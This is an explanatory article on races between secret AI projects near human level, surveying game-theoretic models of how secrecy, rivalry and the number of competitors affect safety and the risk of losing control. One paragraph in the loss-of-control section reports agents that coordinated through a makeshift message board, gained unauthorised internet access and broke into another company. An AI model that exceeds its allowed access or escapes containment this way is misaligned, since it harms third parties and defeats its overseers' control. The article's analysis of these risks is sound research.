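# Races between secret AI projects near human level and the risk of losing control

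## What a race between secret AI projects is, and why it could be dangerous

A race between secret AI projects is a competition between developers to build much more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do, while hiding how far they have got. These developers, called *factions* here, may be companies, states, or groups within either. The race is most concerning when each faction is close to *near-human AI*, meaning AI that nearly matches skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. A *secret project* is one that hides either its most capable systems or its rate of progress from rivals and the public.

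Secrecy may be partial. A company can sell one model while its staff use a stronger one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading companies already have internal systems more capable than those open to the public. The *deployment lag* is the time between a project gaining a capability and rivals being able to observe it. During this lag, a rival has to guess whether it is ahead or behind, and if it wrongly thinks it is behind, it may drop precautions unnecessarily.

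Scholars disagree about whether states are in such a race today. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States and China are in one, partly because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

### Why near-human level changes the race

As long as people do most of the research, a project that is six months ahead tends to stay about six months ahead. Near-human AI could change this, because a project can use its own system to help build the next one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge it again. Software improvements matter most in the near term, because a project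 can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Once systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on what economists call the returns to research effort (*r*). Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and *r* measures whether the growing workforce more than makes up for that. If *r* is below 1, progress slows; at exactly 1, it stays steady; above 1, it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold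 within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Suppose one project speeds up its research tenfold six months before its rival does. In those six months it does five years' worth of research at the old pace, while the rival does half a year's worth, even though the lead is still six months by the calendar. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the prospect of such a lead strongly tempts states that want to overtake a rival, despite the danger.

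A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that even a small lead would be enough, because once AI research is automated, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only widen. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data, and Chan and colleagues list several obstacles that could slow the loop: experiments use scarce computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Rendall and colleagues report the argument that espionage by rivals would make any advantage short-lived, along with James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superhuman AI.

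Factions can fear a sudden jump even if this dispute is never settled, because a faction that cannot see inside a rival's project cannot rule out that the jump has already happened. An advance in software requires no new factory that an outsider might notice. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing.

### Where the question came from

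*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses a debate in which several authors wanted regulation to slow progress towards machines that could design their own successors. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and sometimes cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who heard a similar argument at the West Point military academy. Cadets and staff there agreed that the American military would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

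The comparison with nuclear weapons received a fuller treatment from Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in *Arms races and intelligence explosions*. They found three differences.

- **The size of a lead.** The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not turn its early monopoly into lasting dominance. With AI, a state a few months behind might be many technological generations behind. Shulman and Armstrong thought it much more probable that a gap of that size would let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals than that any single generation of technology would.
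- **Danger during development.** Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb, did consider whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that this was extremely improbable. History therefore gives little guide to whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk of global catastrophe. With AI, the research itself may carry that risk.
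- **Verification.** This means ways for one party to check that another is keeping to declared limits. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs skilled people and computers. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can expect punishment afterwards, but a covert intelligence explosion might leave the violator strong enough to withstand it.

They concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do. Their account of verification is now out of date in one respect. AI companies invest a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined, and data centres on that scale are hard to hide, though it is easier to hide what the computers inside them are doing.

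### Loss of control and the price of caution

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. Official definitions are similar. Bengio and colleagues define it as systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

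An AI system can misbehave without escaping control. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, meant to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This was a failure of containment, which would have become a loss of control if nobody had been able to shut the agents down.

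According to Bengio and colleagues, a full loss of control requires three conditions. The AI system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this outcome is. Some consider it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Competition affects these conditions through the *safety-speed trade-off*, the assumption that precautions slow a project, so that dropping them raises its chance of finishing first. In an example from Shulman and Armstrong, more computing power lets AI systems work faster or in many more copies. This speeds up research, but people can no longer supervise the work in detail. Racing may reduce safety even if no project cuts any tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that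 a faster race leaves less time at each level of capability to learn how to make systems of that level safe.

The trade-off may not always hold. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models its strength as a variable that can be zero or even negative where only safe products perform well in the market. The paper's example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it were unreliable. A secret system used only inside its developer's laboratory is not subject to this pressure from customers.

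### Two projects and a month of testing

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can trap both sides. Projects A and B are level. Each can spend a month testing its system before the final step or skip the testing. Testing cuts the chance that the system escapes control from 20% to 5%. If both projects make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one skips testing, that one is certain to finish first. Only the system that finishes first can cause a disaster.

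The example also needs a value for each outcome. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a faction's own success the value 1 and a disaster the value 0. They call the value it loses when a rival succeeds instead *enmity*, on a scale from 0 (it does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as disaster). The disaster is worth 0 to every faction, whichever one caused it, which makes it a *common disaster*. With enmity at 1, the average results are these:

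| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 0.475, B 0.475; disaster risk 5% | A 0, B 0.80; disaster risk 20% |
| **A skips** | A 0.80, B 0; disaster risk 20% | A 0.40, B 0.40; disaster risk 20% |

Whatever B does, A gets more by skipping testing, and the same is true for B, so both skip it. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which neither project gains by changing its own choice alone. Both projects end up worse off than if both had tested, and the risk of disaster is four times as high.

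Lower enmity helps, but it doesn't guarantee that both projects will test. At an enmity of 0.2, a project that expects its rival to test gets 0.855 by testing and 0.80 by skipping, so mutual testing becomes an equilibrium. Mutual skipping remains one too, since a project that expects its rival to skip gets 0.72 by skipping and 0.64 by testing. Each project's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks there is more than about a 41% chance that B is secretly skipping, A does better to skip, so secrecy can do harm even when both projects would rather be careful.

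*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which players race however large the potential catastrophe is. The example shows one way this can happen. If B skips testing and is going to win, the risk is 20% whether or not A tests, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect A's decision.

### Whose failure counts

"The risk of disaster" in a race can mean the chance that one given project fails, the chance that the winner fails, or the chance that any project fails. These can differ a great deal. Suppose a careful project has a 5% chance of losing control of its system and a hasty one has a 20% chance, and the hasty one is 70% likely to win. The chance that the winner fails is an average weighted by each project's chance of winning:

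0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%

The chance that at least one of them fails, if the failures are independent, is higher:

1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%

The chance that at least one project fails also rises with the number of projects, even if none becomes less careful. If five projects each have a 5% risk of failing, that chance is about 23%, although the winner's risk is still 5%.

Jensen and colleagues calculate both the risk from the winner alone and the risk from any project, while Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety. Counting only the winner makes sense if only the finished system can do great harm and the winner can then stop everyone else. For secret projects near human level, the risk from any project seems the better measure, because each may be running capable systems internally well before anyone has won. However, the 23% figure depends on projects failing independently.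 Bengio and colleagues observe that separately developed models can share weaknesses. Shared weaknesses make it less likely that at least one project fails, but more likely that several fail together.

### War and domination by the winner

A race could end badly without any AI escaping control. Rendall and colleagues separate loss of control from the older dangers of being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war. A state that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, with missiles or through computer networks, even if the rival's AI was perfectly obedient. The winner could also use an obedient AI to dominate others, and Shulman and Armstrong mention permanent totalitarianism as one possible result of a national monopoly.

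The dangers affect one another. Fear of domination is a large part of why a rival's success looks as bad as disaster, so it raises enmity and the temptation to skip the month of testing. A measure against one danger may also increase another. For example, an attack on a reckless project might prevent loss of control but start a war. Shulman and Armstrong also thought that a power with a decisive advantage might use it to enforce safety rules on everyone and take the later steps slowly. This would reduce the risk of an accident but leave the rest of the world dependent on that power's restraint.

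## One-shot models: rivals, hostility and what each side knows

In the example of two projects and a month of testing, each project had only two options, each with a fixed risk. Economists and political scientists have built fuller models in which factions decide how careful to be. Many of these are one-shot games, in which each faction chooses once, without seeing its rivals' choices, and the outcome depends on all the choices.

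### The basic race

Armstrong and colleagues built the standard model of the race. Each of *n* projects has a capability *c*, a single number representing its talent, money and ideas, which is drawn at random from 0 to *µ* with every value equally likely. Each project then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a project down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the project with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a project values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster at 0.

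The size of µ determines how much ability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a project's score. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest possible project can overtake the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all. If µ is 10, differences in ability usually outweigh the gain from dropping precautions. A higher µ lowers the risk in every version of the model.

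### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium for three cases, in which each project knows nobody's capability, only its own, or everyone's. A race between secret projects is closest to the second case, because a project can test its own systems but has to guess how good its rivals' are.

If no project knows even its own capability, they all face the same decision and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them trims its safety by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the trim gains it *d* × *es*/µ. However, if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by *d*. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so this costs it *d*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

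s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

When µ is at least *en*, every project chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

With private knowledge, a project of capability *x* is stronger than all its rivals with probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Balancing the gain against the cost in the same way gives:

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

A strong project will probably win anyway, so cutting corners would mostly put that win at risk, while a weak project gives up little by cutting them because it will probably lose. Averaged over the possible winners, the risk of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ ≤ en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) when µ is larger.

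With public knowledge, the two strongest projects settle the matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning in this way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its safety until the runner-up no longer cares which of these happens:

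s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.3, so the risk is 70%. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6. A lead of *e* or more allows complete safety.

The average lead among *n* projects is µ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below *e*. For larger µ, the term (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) is added to the risk, because any lead beyond *e* does not reduce the risk further.

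### A worked example

When two projects have maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 2, having no knowledge leads each to choose safety *s* = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk. With private knowledge, each project sets its safety to half its own capability. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. With public knowledge, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead also averages 2/3, but it exceeds 1 a quarter of the time, so the winner's safety averages only 58% and the risk is 42%.

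| Risk of disaster (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | No knowledge | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two projects | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five projects | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With five projects, the private and public cases are almost the same, because the leader is rarely more than 1 ahead and so hardly any of its lead is wasted.

### Why more knowledge can raise the risk

A project that doesn't know its own capability has to treat itself as average. It then has a fair chance of winning without taking risks, which gives it a reason to be careful. Weak projects lose that reason once they learn their own capability. If projects also learn each other's capabilities, even strong ones become reckless when they are closely matched.

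The gap in risk between private and public knowledge grows as ability matters more. With private knowledge, a dangerous outcome requires every project to be weak, since a strong one would win while taking care, whereas with public knowledge it is enough for the top two to be close in ability. At µ = 10, with two projects and full enmity, the risk is about 1% with private knowledge and about 10% with public knowledge, so on these figures secrecy between rivals reduces the risk.

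The result reverses when both enmity and µ are low. With two projects and both values at 0.5, the risks are 50% with no knowledge, 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. A runner-up that hardly minds losing will not gamble to overtake, so a leader that knows the size of its lead can be much safer even when that lead is small. A project that doesn't know the gap has to allow for a rival close behind it.

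The no-knowledge case is the safest throughout, but projects near human level probably can't achieve it. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. A project whose systems already do much of its research has a better idea of both, and it knows its own capability even if secrecy hides its rivals'.

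### Lowering hostility

Less enmity means less risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Hiding capabilities might therefore keep enmity high, which weakens the case for secrecy even where it lowers risk in their formulas.

Rivals could also share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the same model with a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing less bad, which has the same effect on behaviour as lower enmity. Suppose each of two fully hostile projects pledges half the prize, and regards money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.63, and in the worked example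 the risk with public knowledge falls from 42% to 28%. The pledge works only if the projects believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. It would be even harder to hold a state to its pledge once it had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### When luck helps decide the race

In the basic race, the highest score wins for certain. Research rarely works like that, since a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is:

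1/(1 + exp(−m × k))

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0 each side has an equal chance of winning, and as *m* grows the result approaches that of the basic race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5, and 73% when it is 10.

Luck makes most races safer because a state gains less by cutting corners. It also changes whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above that. No knowledge is still at least as safe as private knowledge at every value of *m*.

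Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the switch by two opposing effects of openness. If states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader has little reason to hurry. If they discover that they are close, they cut safety drastically. When small leads decide the race, the second effect is stronger. As luck becomes more important, states gain very little by cutting corners in a close race, and both quickly become more careful. When knowledge is private, most of the risk comes from states that believe they are weak, and their behaviour changes more slowly.

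Public knowledge can become the safer condition even when luck does not outweigh effort. At *m* = 6, a state that drops all its precautions still beats an equally capable and completely careful rival more than 99% of the time.

It is hard to say whether secrecy or openness would be better in a race near human level. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high in the final stages of a race or where research is well established, which would favour secrecy near the end. That fits a race in which the remaining step is to apply more computing power to a known method. If the step needs a new idea, luck matters more and openness looks better. Beliefs also matter, since a state that wrongly thinks small leads are decisive will take needless risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the danger in this way.

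### Knowing a rival's position and having its methods

So far, "public knowledge" has meant knowing how capable a rival is. Publishing the research itself has a different effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates that effect for a race between AI companies. Each company chooses once what share of its computing power to use for improving its systems. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company.

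Gan sets up the model so that three racing companies spend half their computing power on this research, take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The time and the risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats 75% as the top of a range that starts at 25%. The differences between arrangements are therefore more informative than the absolute figures. If one rule set the same research share for all three companies to get the best joint result, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

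Ideal open publication leads to the same slow pace without any rule. If every company releases its findings immediately, they all work from the same most advanced system. No company can get ahead by speeding up, and each one bears all the danger that its own research adds.

Real publication would fall short of this. Gan observes that delaying release or keeping some research private gives a company a head start, which brings back part of the contest. The deployment lag in a race between secret projects is one such delay. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. For two hostile states, then, the result mainly helps to identify the private head start as what drives the race. Revealing that a rival is close while keeping the methods secret leaves that head start in place, and Armstrong and colleagues found that openness could do harm in this situation.

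### How the number of rivals matters

In the basic race, extra projects raise the risk both when the projects have no knowledge and when knowledge is public. In the no-knowledge case, this is because a project that trims its safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but its recklessness harms it only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals.

With private knowledge, extra projects can lower the risk, because only weak projects gamble and the strongest project is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. At an enmity of 0.5, five projects are safer than two once µ is above about 3.8. At that point the risk with two projects is already only about 5%, so extra projects help mainly in races that are already fairly safe.

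Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by modelling how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

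They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI and above which firms expect to lose but race anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 10, and the risk of disaster is 20%. With two equal firms, each expects 0.8 × 10/2 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. With five, each expects 0.8 × 10/5 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that withdraws while the others continue still faces the disaster and gives up its chance of the prize, so it expects −2. In this example the critical number is four. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, suggests that this result helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing heavily in it.

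More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so limits on computing power could increase the risk.

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also argue that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A secret project would find this hard because it would have to show its rivals some of what it is doing. In Gan's model, even a visible commitment may not slow rivals down. With three companies, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

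In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises as the number of companies grows from two to four. With two, each spends 11% of its computing power on improving its systems and the risk is 53%. With three, each spends 50% and the risk is 75%. With four or five, each spends 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%.

By contrast, in the model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. When strength counts heavily in the contest and each player values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, Polborn's formula gives a risk of catastrophe of 42% with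 two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is completely reckless, because a player gains nothing by being careful when the others are not.

The models' results differ because they make different assumptions about when carelessness does harm. In the basic race, a project's carelessness matters only if it wins, so the expected harm from carelessness shrinks as rivals are added. In Polborn's model, the least careful player endangers itself whether or not it wins, so adding rivals hardly reduces the expected harm. It does reduce the benefit of carelessness, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide a contest among many players.

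Polborn's assumption fits secret projects better, since any of them may fail before the race is won. But his players share one threshold, so ten equally careless players are no more dangerous than one. Gan tests a version in which every company brings its own fixed amount of danger. Companies may become more careful as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five companies. More rivals therefore probably mean more danger overall, even if they don't make each project more reckless.

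### When a state gains by stopping

The models described so far deal with how careful a faction will be while it races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would do better to stop. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all economically useful work) or pause until superintelligence is as safe as possible. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no such risk if it paused.

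The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, which they note carry great uncertainty. In one large survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

The result depends on four quantities. The first is the gap in capability between the two states. The second is the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The third is the cost of losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The fourth is uncertainty about the technology, σ, which works like luck in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10 in that model.

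For two equally capable states, the model gives these thresholds:

| | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | A state pauses whatever its rival does if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. Between these values, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this range "Trust".

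Their model allows losing control to be far worse than losing the race, which they present as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. On the enmity scale, however, a high *C* is the same as low enmity, because enmity measures only how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster. The conversion is *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). In the first row, a mutual pause is stable when enmity is below about 0.39, and each state pauses regardless of what the other does when it is below about 0.10. States therefore have reason to stop if they see loss of control as much worse than defeat, even if they do not become more generous.

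Secrecy matters most in the Trust range, because a state has to judge whether its rival has paused. In the first row, if *C* is 2, a state does better to pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival is pausing. If *C* is 4, it needs only 31% confidence. Fear of losing control can therefore make up for some distrust, but near the lower threshold a moderate suspicion of a hidden project is enough to restart the race.

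When one state is ahead, the two may choose differently. With a capability gap of 0.2 and *C* at 2, the leader pauses whether or not the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, since that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall risk of losing control is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. Judging whether real leaders would use an advantage this way takes strategic argument as well as models.

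Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. This shows that concern has spread, but not how governments weigh loss of control against defeat by a rival, which is what *C* measures.

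The thresholds also depend on the 15%, which sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. The values in the first row would be 2.9 and 5.2 if it were 5%, and 0.6 and 21 if it were 30%. A more dangerous technology therefore makes a mutual pause easier to keep, but it makes pausing alone much harder to justify, because the rival that races gains a bigger advantage.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

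In a one-shot model, projects choose once and at the same time, so they can't respond to what a rival does. Real projects can slow down when a rival slows down, or retaliate when it cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is among the papers that model rivals who keep adjusting their speed. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. They can only do that if they can see the rival's trials, so this incentive to wait would be weak between secret projects.

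A Nash equilibrium also requires each project to predict correctly how careful the others will be. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that projects might reach the equilibrium step by step, each cutting its safety a little in response to cuts by the others. But projects that hide their conduct cannot see each other's cuts. They might settle on more safety than the model predicts if each expects the others to be careful, or on less if each expects them to be careless. Knowing a rival's capability does not solve this problem, because two equally capable projects may take very different precautions.

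The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster makes the basic race look safer than it may be. With public knowledge and full enmity, the runner-up takes no precautions in equilibrium, but this does no harm in the model because the runner-up's system never runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. Overall risk then rises regardless of what the states know, for two reasons. Part of the benefit of each state's caution now goes to its rival, so each state invests less in safety. The loser is also usually the weaker state, which tends to be less careful. With no knowledge and an enmity of 0.9, states that had been choosing less than complete safety cut their safety by a further 45% when winner and loser count equally. If the race is also highly decisive, it can become extremely dangerous even at low enmity.

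All these models assume that safety precautions reduce speed or strength, though perhaps only slightly. In the basic race, halving the speed lost to precautions has the same effect as doubling µ. In the worked example with two projects, this would cut the risk from 33% to 8% with private knowledge, and from 42% to 23% with public knowledge.

Gan's model suggests that competition would offset part of such a gain. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the pace stayed the same. But because the work would be safer, the three companies would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

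## Models over time: when hidden progress prevents restraint

Real races last for months or years, which gives factions time to watch one another and to make agreements or break them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why restraint is so hard to coordinate.

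### Stopping when rivals can see it

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, both face a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster may strike. At a constant hazard of 0.2, for example, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

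In the model, a firm that stops cannot start again. Fudenberg and Koh defend this assumption in a revised version of the paper by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a ceiling that the technology never passes in any equilibrium. A firm expects to gain the most from continuing when it believes its rival will advance no further. Continuing for a moment raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. The ceiling is the level beyond which this risk exceeds the percentage gain, so that even a firm with this belief would stop.

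Both firms stop by that point because each can predict the other's response. If one firm stops at the ceiling, its rival faces a competitor that is no longer advancing, so the rival stops too. The firm that stops first can therefore count on the other stopping immediately, and neither gains by going further. The argument also works for more than two firms, provided that each can see the others stop.

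One of the paper's examples shows how high the ceiling can be. The prize available to a firm grows with its technology at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time, and a firm that pulls ahead also takes a larger share. For two level firms, the larger share adds another 0.5 to the rate of gain. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The ceiling is where the hazard reaches 0.8:

0.2 × exp(0.4t) = 0.8, which gives t ≈ 3.5

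In one equilibrium, both firms go all the way to this ceiling, with about a 78% chance of a disaster on the way. If the firms always split the market equally, and so had no share to compete for, they would stop at about 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster. Perfect observation therefore limits how far a race goes, but the limit can be far beyond what is safe.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A secret project would not immediately know that its rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay before the news arrives. A firm that stops first is stuck at its current level while its rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues until the rival hears the news and stops too. If news travels slowly enough, neither firm wants to stop first, so there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain, even where perfect observation would have ended the race.

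The paper works this out for a constant hazard of 1, so that a disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the firm discounts future profits at a rate of 0.1. If both stop now, each firm's future is worth 10 times its current rate of profit. If both race forever, it is worth about 1.2 times that rate. The endless race can sustain itself only if the average delay is longer than:

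(1 − 0.5 + 0.25)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 15 units of time

This is fifteen times as long as the average wait for a disaster. So two firms can avoid an endless race even with very poor monitoring if both understand the danger and each knows that the other does, because a joint stop is worth so much more to them.

Both firms may still continue past the ceiling, because each would rather stop second and gain a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped. When this news arrives quickly enough, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

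### Doubting that a rival will ever stop

A faction may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that each firm is a "crazy" type that never stops. In a race between secret projects, this type could represent a state whose leaders dismiss the risk of losing control, or one that announces a halt but continues elsewhere. *Trust* here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

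The outcome depends on which of three zones trust falls in. With the numbers above and an average delay of two units of time, the zones are:

| Trust | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, or may race forever |
| Above about 17% | An endless race between two willing firms becomes unlikely as trust grows; at 50% trust, its probability is at most about 4% |

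These thresholds are low because the race in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth taking. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, no firm ever stops unless trust is at least about 38%. Distrust is therefore most harmful when factions think the danger is moderate.

Faster monitoring has two opposing effects. Both firms can stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. Faster monitoring helps a firm that stops first, because its rival will respond sooner. But it also tempts a firm to break an agreement to stop together, because the firm loses less by continuing to develop until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

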